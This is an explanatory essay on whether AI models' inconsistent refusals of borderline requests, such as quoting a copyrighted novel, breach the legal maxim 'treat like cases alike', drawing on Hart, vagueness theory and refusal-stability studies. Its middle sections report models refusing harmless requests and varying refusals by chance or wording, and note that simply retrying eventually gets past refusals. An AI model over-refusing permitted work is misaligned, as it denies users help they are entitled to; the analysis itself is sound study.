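# Treating Like Cases Alike as a Standard for AI Systems' Boundary Decisions

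## What does "treat like cases alike" mean, and what is a borderline case?

"Treat like cases alike" is a maxim of legal and moral philosophy. It means that people whose cases are alike in the relevant respects should receive the same treatment, such as the same sentence for the same crime or the same tax on the same income. Lawyers mostly invoke it against judges and officials, but its wording is not limited to them, and AI companies have put their models in a somewhat similar position. The language model behind a chat service such as ChatGPT receives requests from a great many people and helps with some and refuses others under rules its developer wrote.

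Suppose two users, Ruth and Daniel, ask the same model for the opening three hundred words of a novel still in copyright. The developer's rule forbids the model to reproduce a "substantial" part of such a work. The model gives Ruth the passage but apologizes to Daniel and offers him a summary. Three hundred words is a small fraction of a novel but much more than a line, so either answer looks defensible on its own. Daniel could still complain that Ruth got the passage and he didn't, without claiming that the rule is bad or that he had a right to the text. His complaint rests on the like-cases principle. What the principle requires depends on what makes two cases alike and on what happens when a rule's wording doesn't settle a case.

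### Aristotle and Hart on like treatment

Writers on the principle usually trace it to Book V of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle treats justice in distribution as a proportion with at least four terms, two people and the two shares they receive. The distribution is just when the ratio between the shares matches the ratio between the people's merits. If one partner has twice the merit of the other and they have 30 coins to divide, they should get 20 and 10. Aristotle says quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. He adds that everyone agrees shares should follow merit in some sense, but they disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence.

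In *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, a paper on equality before the law, Thomsen doubts that the maxim is Aristotle's, because the passage people cite seems to be about allotting goods by desert. The doubt looks fair, since nothing in the passage concerns an official who applies one rule to case after case. Still, in that passage Aristotle already treats proportion as a fixed requirement and what to measure as open to dispute.

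The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made that combination explicit in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In its eighth chapter, "Justice and Morality", he distinguishes injustice from other wrongs. A man who is grossly cruel to his child does something wrong, even wicked, but it would be strange to call him unjust. The word would fit if he punished one of his children more harshly than the others for the same fault. Justice concerns how people stand relative to each other, and its leading precept is "Treat like cases alike", to which Hart adds "and treat different cases differently".

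On its own the precept cannot guide anybody, since any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. Hart therefore divides justice into a constant part, the precept, and a varying part, the criterion that settles which likenesses count for a given purpose. He compares the word "tall": a tall child may be the same height as a short man, because the standard shifts with the kind of thing one is measuring. A homicide law that singled out red-haired murderers for different treatment would be unjust, and so would one that treated the sane and the insane the same. (Some legal theorists have gone further and called the precept empty, on the ground that the criterion does all the work.)

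For Hart, the source of the criterion depends on what is being criticised. If the complaint is about how an official applied a law, the law itself supplies the criterion, and two people are alike in the relevant way if both did what it forbids. The law cannot supply the criterion when the complaint is about the law itself, and people with different moral outlooks may never agree on one. Sometimes the law's purpose helps. Few would dispute, for example, that a scheme for relieving poverty ought to take account of need. Ruth and Daniel are alike in the two respects the rule makes relevant in their case, which are whether the novel is in copyright and how much of it they want.

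### Formal justice

Philosophers use "formal justice" to mean applying a rule evenly, whatever the rule's merits. *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022) finds in Hart a version of this idea that combines the precept "treat like cases alike" with the legal criteria for deciding which cases are alike. For Hart, applying a law justly means applying the same general rule to different cases "without prejudice, interest, or caprice". An official who bears no grudge and takes no bribes still fails this test if they decide on a whim, and this kind of failure matters for AI models.

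Applying a rule consistently "whatever the rule's merits" can mean applying an unjust one. Hart sees no absurdity in conceding that officials justly administered an unjust law that shut Black people out of the public parks, provided that they punished only people who had really broken it and gave each of them a fair trial. Hart (1958) had already written in the *Harvard Law Review* that a legal system might apply hideously oppressive laws with perfect impartiality between the people it oppressed. Thomsen distinguishes injustice in a law from injustice in its application. Apartheid South Africa wrote racial distinctions into the law itself, whereas a judge who lets prejudice distort her reading of a race-neutral law goes wrong in applying it.

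An AI developer can fail in the same two ways. It could ban its model from quoting any novel, even one two centuries old. A model that refused every such request would be formally just but useless to a student who wanted to quote Jane Austen. Or the developer could write a sensible rule that the model applies to Daniel but not to Ruth, which would be unfair to Daniel.

Formal justice also depends on someone being able to tell who has done what the law forbids, because Hart's formula is that officials apply the law to all those, and only those, who are alike in having done so. If the word "substantial" does not settle whether three hundred words is too much, the formula does not determine the answer to Ruth's request or Daniel's taken alone. It requires only that the two of them get the same answer.

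### Vehicles in the park

Hart's rule against taking a vehicle into a public park is probably the best-known example in the philosophy of law. The rule plainly excludes cars, but its wording does not settle whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. In the 1958 article, Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it at all, and that around this core lies a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction cannot settle cases in the penumbra because the facts do not come already classified. Someone has to decide whether the word covers them and take responsibility for that decision.

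Debatable cases like these are borderline cases, where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, it is widely agreed that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The entry also distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to some method of inquiry from absolute ones, which no inquiry could settle. If a model is unsure whether a novel is still in copyright, a couple of dates will usually settle the question, but it is hard to think of a fact that would settle whether three hundred words is a substantial part of the novel. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, points out that for many vague words it is open which features count and how to weigh them, as well as where to put the threshold. "Substantial" seems to be such a word, since forty words that name the murderer may be a more substantial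 part of a crime novel than three hundred words about the weather.

The sorites paradox shows why looking more closely can't reveal where the boundary of a "substantial part" lies. The Greeks posed it about grains of wheat or sand, and its name comes from the Greek for "heap". One word of a novel is not a substantial part of it, and if a passage is not substantial, adding one word will not make it so. Repeating that step ninety thousand times leads to the conclusion that the whole novel is not a substantial part of itself. This is absurd, so the step must fail somewhere. In classical logic, that means there is an exact word count, perhaps 311, at which a passage is not substantial but would become so with one more word. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, accept that there is an exact count and say that people just don't know it. Égré calls their view controversial because it assumes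 a fact of the matter about, for example, who is tall.

The range of borderline cases has no exact edge. For this reason Russell (1923), in *Vagueness*, rejected the proposal that no one should apply a word inside its penumbra, the cases where it is doubtful whether the word applies. Twilight lies between day and night, for example, but the minute it begins is as uncertain as the minute day ends. If a developer instructs an AI model to refuse in borderline cases, it will still be unclear whether some requests are borderline.

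The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that several philosophers think this regress is an illusion, and point out that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people also avoid repeating "know" or "million", and that the repeated phrases are confusing but meaningful. Even if the sceptics are right, the shortcut does not obviously do better. Crispin Wright, one of the sceptics, also concludes that there are no definite borderline cases. Diana Raffman offers some evidence that calling a case borderline is always optional, since a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Two competent readers of "in borderline cases, refuse" could then disagree about whether it applied to Daniel.

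In *The Concept of Law*, Hart used a broader term, "open texture", which the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had introduced. As Zeifert presents it in *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann's claim was that no concept is defined tightly enough to rule out all doubt. We define gold by contrast with other metals and alloys, so we would hesitate if someone brought us gold that was radioactive. A word can therefore be open-textured even if it has caused no trouble so far. In his seventh chapter, "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", Hart explains why better drafting will not remove open texture. People who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their own aim is partly unformed. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet was worth the loss of cars and buses, but had not decided anything about a child's electric toy car, because they never thought of it. Similarly, whoever wrote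 a copyright rule may never have thought of a user who asks for a chapter one sentence at a time over an afternoon.

A person deciding an unforeseen case can only ask whether it resembles the plain case closely enough in the relevant respects. Hart held that the answer is "in effect a choice", though it need not be arbitrary or irrational.

Lon Fuller, a professor at Harvard Law School, thought that even this gave too much weight to the rule's words. He asked about a truck, "in perfect working order", that people want to set up in the park as a war memorial. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller was mainly challenging the core, not the penumbra. In his view, the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but no one can know whether the rule excludes it without considering the rule's purpose. If he was right, there are fewer plain cases than there seem to be. For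 example, a novelist who has lost her files might ask a model for the second chapter of her own book. She is clearly asking for a substantial part of a copyrighted work, but it is not clear whom a refusal would protect.

Ordinary speakers show the same uncertainty when researchers ask them to classify things. Everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle, but people disagree about whether an elevator is one. Individuals can also be inconsistent in their own answers, as subjects were in a 1978 experiment by the psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg, which Égré cites. Inconsistency about borderline cases is therefore not unique to machines. Keeping an open mind does not always avoid it, because some cases require a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia advises someone who learns that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" to stop believing that it is seaworthy. That is good advice about belief,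 but a harbourmaster still has to let the ferry sail or keep it in port. Similarly, a model that gives Daniel no answer has refused him.

### Harm predicates in the rules for AI models

Developers' rules for their models rely heavily on words like these. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the *Model Spec*, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. Apart from marked commentary, the main body of the *Model Spec* (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model. The "red-line principles" in its overview begin by declaring human safety and human rights "paramount". "Safety" has clear instances and many borderline ones. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the content categories in an earlier version from February 2025. They include information hazards, which the model should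 withhold, and "sensitive" content such as erotica and gore, which it may produce in "appropriate contexts".

A word in a behaviour rule on which the decision to help turns, such as "harmful", "dangerous" or "sensitive", is a harm predicate. "Substantial" does the same job in the copyright rule. When a request is a borderline case of the predicate, the model's choice to help, help in part or refuse is a boundary decision. (Helping in part might mean quoting Daniel two sentences and summarising the rest.)

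OpenAI's first *Model Spec*, of 2024, dealt with copyright partly by example. The rule, as Mowshowitz quoted it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, was to "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while striving to be helpful. It gave two examples, the lyrics of a song and the text of a paywalled article, which Mowshowitz thought were importantly different. The start of a novel is neither, so applying the rule to it means asking how much it resembles each, which is the kind of reasoning Hart described. The rule in Ruth and Daniel's case is a little more exact because it concerns an amount, but it doesn't specify one.

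Égré describes how a classification model learns from labelled examples, without a definition of the class, and assigns each new item a probability of belonging to it. Someone must still choose the probability at which the label applies, and that choice depends partly on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Three kinds of variation

The story of Ruth and Daniel doesn't yet explain why they got different answers, and how the like-cases principle applies depends on the reason. Perhaps they typed exactly the same words under the same settings, and the model had no information about either of them. The answers can still differ because models normally choose their text partly at random, a procedure called sampling. Variation that doesn't depend on any feature of the request or the user is called noise.

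Suppose instead that the requests were only nearly identical. Ruth wrote "Quote me the opening of the book" and Daniel wrote "Reproduce the opening of the book". These are like cases if the difference in wording is irrelevant under the rule. It seems irrelevant when the words are near-synonyms, but much less so if Daniel adds that he means to sell printed copies. If "reproduce" reliably leads to refusals and "quote" does not, the decisions vary with a feature of the request that should not matter, so the variation is not noise.

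The answers may also have varied with who was asking, for example because Daniel's spelling suggested that English was not his first language, or his name suggested where his family came from. Thomsen imagines a court that gives people with a certain property prison terms 25 per cent longer than others get for the same crime. If the property is premeditation, and premeditation merits the extra time, the court has treated no one unequally. If the property is having the wrong parents, the longer term is a clear case of inequality before the law. Likewise, a user who shows that she owns the rights to the novel gives the model a reason to treat her differently, but a foreign surname does not. Variation that follows a feature that should not matter, whether a surname or a synonym, is a systematic difference.

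One pair of answers cannot show whether the model refused Daniel because of chance, the word "reproduce" or his surname, since the refusal would read the same in each case. To find out, someone would have to send each version of the request many times and compare how often the model refuses.

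## Why does the same request get different answers, and how often?

When Ruth and Daniel type exactly the same words and get different answers, the usual reason is sampling, which means the company running the model has chosen to have it pick its words partly at random. Turning sampling off removes most of this variation, but not all of it, and doesn't address the differences that arise when two users ask for the same passage in slightly different words.

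### How a model picks its words

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it takes in the request and whatever it has written so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, so the software turns them into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

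Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the reply, and repeats the process for the next token.

The formula divides every score by the temperature, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them. Suppose that only two tokens have a real chance of opening the reply to Daniel, "Here" and "Sorry", and that "Here" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. This falls to 0.19 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.03 at 0.3. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so at that setting software takes the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. Companies have a reason not to use it for everything.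 Larsen (2026) notes in *The Instability of Safety* that higher temperatures make text more diverse, though they can also make it less coherent.

The first few draws matter more than later ones, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next step. A reply that starts with "Sorry" will most likely continue with an apology and a reason, while one that starts with "Here is the opening" will most likely go on to give the opening. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) mentions earlier research suggesting that safety behaviour is concentrated in the first tokens of a response. If that is right, one unlucky draw at the start can turn a reply that would probably have helped Daniel into a refusal.

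The opening words of a reply don't always determine whether it is a refusal. Jordan compared a program that looks for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply with two AI judges that read the reply itself. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the program counted 32.8 per cent of replies as refusals and the judges only 20.9 per cent, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the program counted 7.0 per cent and the judges 11.5 per cent, because the model tended to begin its refusals conversationally. Many recent models also write out some reasoning before they reply, so the random draw that decides the outcome may happen in text the user never sees.

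### How often two identical requests part ways

Suppose someone sends one request to a model many times under fixed settings. The share of runs that end in refusal is the refusal probability, p. If Ruth and Daniel both send that request and the draws are independent, there are two ways for their answers to differ. The model can refuse Ruth and help Daniel, with probability p(1 − p), or help Ruth and refuse Daniel, with probability (1 − p)p. The discordance is the sum of the two:

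$$D = 2p(1-p)$$

If p is 0.02, the discordance is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.04, so roughly four pairs of users in a hundred get different answers. If p is 0.1, the discordance is 0.18. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5, so even a model that in effect tossed a coin would treat two users alike half the time.

A low discordance may not console a user who was refused. If the model refused Daniel, the probability that it helped Ruth is 1 − p, which is 50 per cent when p is 0.5 and 98 per cent when p is 0.02. When refusals are rare, few pairs are discordant, but nearly everyone else who makes the same request as a refused user is helped.

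The chance of some disagreement also grows with the number of people who ask. For n users it is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1, the chance is 18 per cent for two users, 41 per cent for five and 88 per cent for twenty. Several of the studies below count a request as inconsistent if any one of its runs differs from the rest, so the inconsistency they report depends partly on how many runs they used.

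An overall refusal rate doesn't measure how often a model answers the same request differently. A model that refuses 10 per cent of all requests might refuse the same tenth every time, so that two answers to the same request never differ (a discordance of zero). Or it might refuse each request one time in ten, so that two answers differ 18 per cent of the time (a discordance of 0.18). Researchers have to send the same request repeatedly to tell these cases apart.

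### Temperature zero

Identical requests can get different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by Horace He for Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round off the rest. With three digits, for example, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because the computer rounds at every step, the order of addition can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was rounded off in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Horace He added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A model's scores come from a huge number of these additions, so a different order can shift them slightly.

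Thinking Machines Lab thinks the usual explanation for different answers to the same request misses the real cause. Graphics chips do thousands of calculations at once, and many engineers had blamed them for adding up the results in whatever order the calculations finish. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on such a chip, gave exactly the same result each time. The calculation that produces a model's scores also doesn't normally use addition whose order depends on which part finishes first.

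The essay traces the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on how many requests there are, so that it uses the whole chip. Daniel's scores can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service when he submitted his request, though no information from their requests enters his. The server would produce the same output if exactly the same set of requests arrived again, but Daniel can't control that set, so the effect is random for him.

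Such a tiny shift changes the text only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In the essay's main test, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the software with a version that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

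LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and offers a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can change greedy answers, as batch size can, and that in reasoning models a small rounding difference early on can grow into a different chain of thought.

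A model's wording can change without its decision changing, and it hardly matters whether the model says "Queens" or "New York City". In Larsen's tests at temperature zero, a much smaller Alibaba model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered each request five times. Its five replies were exactly the same for only 17.6 per cent of requests, but its decision to help, help in part or refuse changed for just 9.2 per cent. Presumably, helping and refusing score almost the same for many of those requests, as one would expect of borderline cases.

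### Same passage, different words

A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same text, but it may answer similar texts differently. Ruth wrote "quote" and Daniel wrote "reproduce," so the model computes different scores for their requests, and the difference can be enough to make it help one of them and refuse the other.

Greedy decoding can make this worse. Suppose "Here" beats "Sorry" by 0.05 points when the request contains "quote" and loses by 0.05 when it contains "reproduce". At a temperature of 1, the refusal probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51, so the wording makes almost no difference, and the two users get different answers about half the time by chance. At temperature zero, the probabilities are 0 and 1, so Ruth always gets the passage and Daniel never does. The discordance between their requests doubles from 0.5 to 1, and random variation becomes a systematic difference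 caused by a synonym. In principle, a user's spelling or surname could have the same effect.

The case is invented, but real models do respond to trivial differences in wording or layout. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes sending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same forty digits with and without spaces between them. The service refused 44 per cent of the requests with spaces and none of those without, though the spaces seem unlikely to make the digits more dangerous. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) also found that small rewordings which kept the meaning could change whether two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, refused a request.

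An app built on a model usually puts its own instructions, the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types, and these can also change the answer. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried four alternative system prompts on five models with 36 questions about protein design. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of the other three changed by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. Ruth and Daniel might therefore send identical requests to the same model through different apps and get different answers because the apps' system prompts differ.

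### Chance in training

Randomness also enters during training. Developers start training from random numbers, and two runs that differ only in those numbers can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained the kind of model that social media platforms use to detect toxic posts, changing only the random starting point. They found that the decision on about 30 per cent of posts could change. The models sometimes disagreed even about posts on which human annotators were unanimous. Disagreement was more common for posts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than for posts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist.

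Gomez and colleagues compare such a decision to a judge flipping a coin, but here the coin is flipped only once, during training. After that, a moderation model of this kind will normally classify the same post the same way for everyone. If chance in training explained Daniel's refusal, the same model would have refused Ruth too. A refused user could still say that an equally good model, trained from a different starting point, would have helped. Chance in training can also lead to different answers for two real users if the company replaces its model with a new version between Daniel's request and Ruth's.

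Models from different companies disagree far more than this. In the main part of the RefusalBench study, Weidener and colleagues put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Some questions concerned harmless human proteins, and others dangerous organisms or toxins. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent for several models, including Amazon's Nova Pro, to about 95 per cent for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Ruth used Nova Pro and Daniel used Kimi K2.6, they would get different answers to at least nine out of ten of these questions. But some of that gap must reflect different policies rather than luck, and formal justice doesn't require two companies to have the same rule.

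### Larsen's test of four models

*The Instability of Safety*, which Larsen revised in October 2026, measures how often one model contradicts itself. Larsen tested four fairly small models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B. The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model answered 876 prompts from two standard collections of harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. It answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). A seed is the number from which software generates its random draws, so a new seed normally means new draws. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

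To sum up the 20 labels for one request, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index, the share of replies that carry the commonest label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c (n_c)}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of replies with label $c$ and $N$ is 20. If a model refuses a request 16 times and complies four times, the index is 0.8. The index is 1 when all replies have the same label, and an even three-way split would give one third. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. The flip rate, a cruder measure, is the percentage of requests that received more than one label.

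| Model | Flip rate at T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 runs | Mean SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 0.944 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 0.938 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 0.938 |

On average, 24.9 per cent of requests flipped at least once in the 20 runs. Among runs at a single temperature, the average rose from 7.8 per cent at zero to 19.4 per cent at 1.0. Some of the flips at zero are probably labelling errors. The single-temperature figures better reflect what users would experience, because two people using the same service would usually get the same temperature setting.

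Even those columns overstate how often two users would be treated differently, because a single odd reply counts as a flip. If a request has a refusal probability of 0.05, twenty runs at fixed settings would include both refusals and help about 64 per cent of the time, but the discordance between two runs is less than 0.1. Larsen also measured how often one reply matched the majority label for its request, which is closer to the individual user's position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 98.7 per cent at temperature zero and 90.3 per cent at 1.0.

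Many flips were also mild, between a refusal and partial help or between partial help and a full answer. The average flip rate across all 20 runs fell from 24.9 per cent to 11.4 per cent when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and to 17.8 per cent when Larsen counted it as compliance. A user might still care about such a difference, as Daniel would if he got two sentences and Ruth got the whole passage.

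Qwen 3 refused most often of the four models, at 92.5 per cent, but had one of the two lowest stability scores. Gemma refused least often, at 78.5 per cent, and was the most stable. Four models are too few to establish a relationship between refusal rate and stability. Within each model, Larsen found that requests with higher compliance rates were less stable, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70, and concluded that models' answers vary more on borderline requests. That may well be right, but the correlation is partly arithmetic, because when a model refuses nearly everything, a request with a high compliance rate will almost always have mixed labels.

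Larsen also estimated how soon a persistent user would get help. In the 454 combinations of model and request where the model complied at least once in 20 runs, the median number of attempts needed was two, and 69 per cent of the combinations would yield help within five. The estimate leaves out the combinations in which the model never complied, about 87 per cent of the total. Larsen presents the effect of retrying as a security weakness, since someone with bad intentions can keep asking. Daniel might have got the passage on his second try, so part of the difference between users could also depend on whether they know it is worth trying again.

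### Copyright requests

The 112 requests about copyrighted material stand out in Larsen's data, with a mean stability index of 0.568 and 89.3 per cent of them unstable. The mean was 0.862 for the 118 requests about hacking, of which 22 per cent were unstable; 0.822 for the 30 about misinformation, of which 20 per cent were unstable; and 0.990 for the 15 about self-harm, none of which were unstable. A request with an index of 0.568, the average for requests like Ruth and Daniel's, gets different labels on two random runs about half the time, or somewhat more if the minority replies are split between two labels.

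Larsen attributes the inconsistent answers to the model's uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. That fits the compliance rate of 45.9 per cent, the highest of any category, and the stability of the self-harm requests, where safety training probably gives clearer guidance. Poor recall could also contribute. A model with 8 billion parameters may garble a page of a novel when reproducing it from memory, and a judge might well label the result partial help.

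The category figures need more caution than the headline flip rates. The requests carried no category labels, so Larsen sorted them afterwards by keyword, and 292 matched no keywords. Larsen doesn't say which model the category figures describe, and they seem inconsistent with the totals. The percentages for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply about 132 unstable requests, but the highest total Larsen reports for any model is 14.3 per cent of 876, or about 125. Perhaps some requests matched the keywords for more than one category. Even so, moderate sorting errors would not eliminate the gap between 89 per cent and 22 per cent.

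The other limits apply to the whole study. All four models are small, and Larsen says larger or commercial ones may behave differently. Most of the requests are for things a model plainly ought to refuse, so their refusal probabilities should be close to 1 and their discordance close to zero. The average discordance is therefore weak evidence about borderline cases, and it would probably have been higher if the collections had contained more of them. Larsen also ran the models without a system prompt, which few commercial products do.

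### Larger models and harmless requests

Jordan's measurements from August 2026 supply some of this missing data. The study is mainly about a persuasion technique, but to prepare for it Jordan sent 7,664 requests from ten public test sets to six commercial models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at the companies' default settings. Most of the requests were harmless but looked unsafe, some were controversial, and 601 were harmful. Whenever a model refused a request that wasn't in the harmful group, Jordan sent it the same request four more times in new conversations.

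For most of the models, about one such request in ten got a mixture of refusals and other replies on the second round. The share was 10.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 11.0 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 9.0 for GPT-5 mini, 11.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, 15.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 1.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jordan warns against ranking the models by these figures, because the two AI judges disagreed most about the replies that were hardest to classify. Depending on how one treats those replies, GPT-5.6 Sol's share could be anywhere from 1.1 to 29.1 per cent. It may still have been the steadiest model, since its replies in Jordan's main experiment were word-for-word identical far more often than other models' replies, which suggests that its default settings involve less randomness.

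Four attempts will also miss much of the inconsistency. If a model refuses a request 90 per cent of the time, four runs will show a mix of answers only about a third of the time. Otherwise they will show four refusals or, very rarely, four helpful answers. But some of the requests that Jordan re-asked must have been refused by chance the first time, which makes this group less stable than requests in general.

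Jordan also found that some refusals don't come from the model. Companies may run a separate classifier, a program that checks each request and can stop it before or while the model writes a reply. Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals on the 7,664 requests, and Anthropic's classifier stopped another 794, of which 517 were for requests that the test sets label harmless. Jordan did not re-ask the requests that the classifier stopped, so the 10.1 per cent covers only about half of what a user of Opus 5 would experience as refusal. A classifier might well be more consistent than a sampled reply when the same text is sent twice, but it could still react to small changes of wording. *Watermark Claims Under Test* suggests that something like this may have happened with the forty digits, where the decision seemed to depend on the prompt and not on anything the model had written, though the evidence fell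 short of proof.

The one-in-ten figure applies only to requests that a model has already refused once. Of all 7,063 requests outside the harmful group, Jordan found mixed answers to 9 (0.1 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol and 144 (2.0 per cent) for Claude Haiku 4.5. The true shares for these test sets must be higher, because Jordan never repeated the requests that a model answered the first time, and the model would have refused some of those on another run. Everyday use probably contains far fewer requests that look unsafe, so most users will seldom see this kind of inconsistency.

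## What makes two borderline requests alike?

Larsen and Jordan sent a model the same request several times, so their cases were clearly alike. It is harder to tell whether requests from real users are alike. One user might ask for the first paragraph of the novel and another for the first page, or one might say she is a teacher while another gives no reason. To apply the like-cases principle to these users, we first need to know which differences matter. The American law professor Peter Westen argued in 1982 that anyone who knows that has no further use for the principle.

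### Westen's charge of emptiness

Westen made the argument in "The Empty Idea of Equality", a *Harvard Law Review* article. As Burton recounts in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, Westen took equality to mean that we should treat like people alike, and asked what "like" could mean. The principle would apply to nobody if "like" meant alike in every respect, and would require the same treatment for everybody if it meant alike in at least one respect. "Like" must therefore mean "alike in a respect that matters morally", and we need a standard for who should get what to say which respects those are. But that standard already settles how to treat each person. Westen concluded that the principle is superfluous, and that lawyers should drop the language of equality because it also leads them into errors.

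Suppose the copyright rule let the model quote up to 100 words to anyone, and Ruth and Daniel each asked for 80. Both would be entitled to the passage. If the model refused Daniel, it would break the rule, and he could point that out without mentioning Ruth. Hart had already said that the precept "treat like cases alike" needs a separate criterion for which cases are alike, and Westen added that once we have that criterion, we don't need the precept.

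Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *In Defense of Equality* (1983) that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is not enough by itself. He thought it was still necessary, because we have no other concept for recognizing that a difference in treatment matters. Westen answered in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983) that equality is empty because of what the word means.

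Kent Greenawalt, another law professor, objected that Westen had defined equality too narrowly. People also use the word for more specific principles that can guide decisions, such as that siblings should get equal treatment or that race should make no difference. "Ignore the user's surname" would be a principle of this kind. Westen could accept all of these as rules without calling them equality, so this part of the dispute seems to be mostly about wording. Chemerinsky made a similar complaint, that Westen had merely hidden the concept under another name.

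Burton's own reply has more to do with harm predicates. He rejects Westen's assumption that a rule's terms dictate when it applies. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Burton imagines one law against hanging the state's governor in effigy and another against hanging anyone, the governor included. Either act might express a political view, and the word "speech" doesn't determine which aspect of the act is important. A court has to ask whether hanging an effigy is like making a speech against the governor, and whether hanging the real governor is like hanging one's spouse. Those comparisons rely on the idea that like cases deserve like treatment. In Burton's view, then, rules and equality depend on each other, so if one is empty the other is too. Since nobody could reason about law without them, he concludes that Westen's method of analysis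 must be at fault.

Burton draws here on the legal scholar Edward Levi, who called legal reasoning "reasoning by example". Levi traced a line of cases about which products are "inherently dangerous", a question that decided when manufacturers were liable for injuries. A Harvard page on *legal reasoning* gives the example of a judge who knows that a train is inherently dangerous and a wagon is not, and must decide how to view a car. Rules for AI models also use "dangerous" as a harm predicate, and a model faces much the same problem as the judge when it receives an unforeseen request.

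Burton probably overstates his case about clear instances. Nobody needs an analogy to see that a whole novel counts as a substantial part of the work. But he seems to be right about three hundred words of it, where Westen's order, in which the rule comes first and the likeness follows from it, fails.

### Treating unlike cases as alike

In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer agrees with Westen that the maxim is close to a useless tautology. He objects to using it to justify precedent, the practice of courts following their earlier decisions even when they think those decisions were mistaken. Courts seldom face exactly the same question twice. When they do, the questions should be called "the same" rather than "similar", just as two people who each own a dark blue 2008 Subaru Outback would say they have the same car. Usually the new case differs from the old one in a way that might matter,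 and a court that follows precedent decides to disregard the difference.

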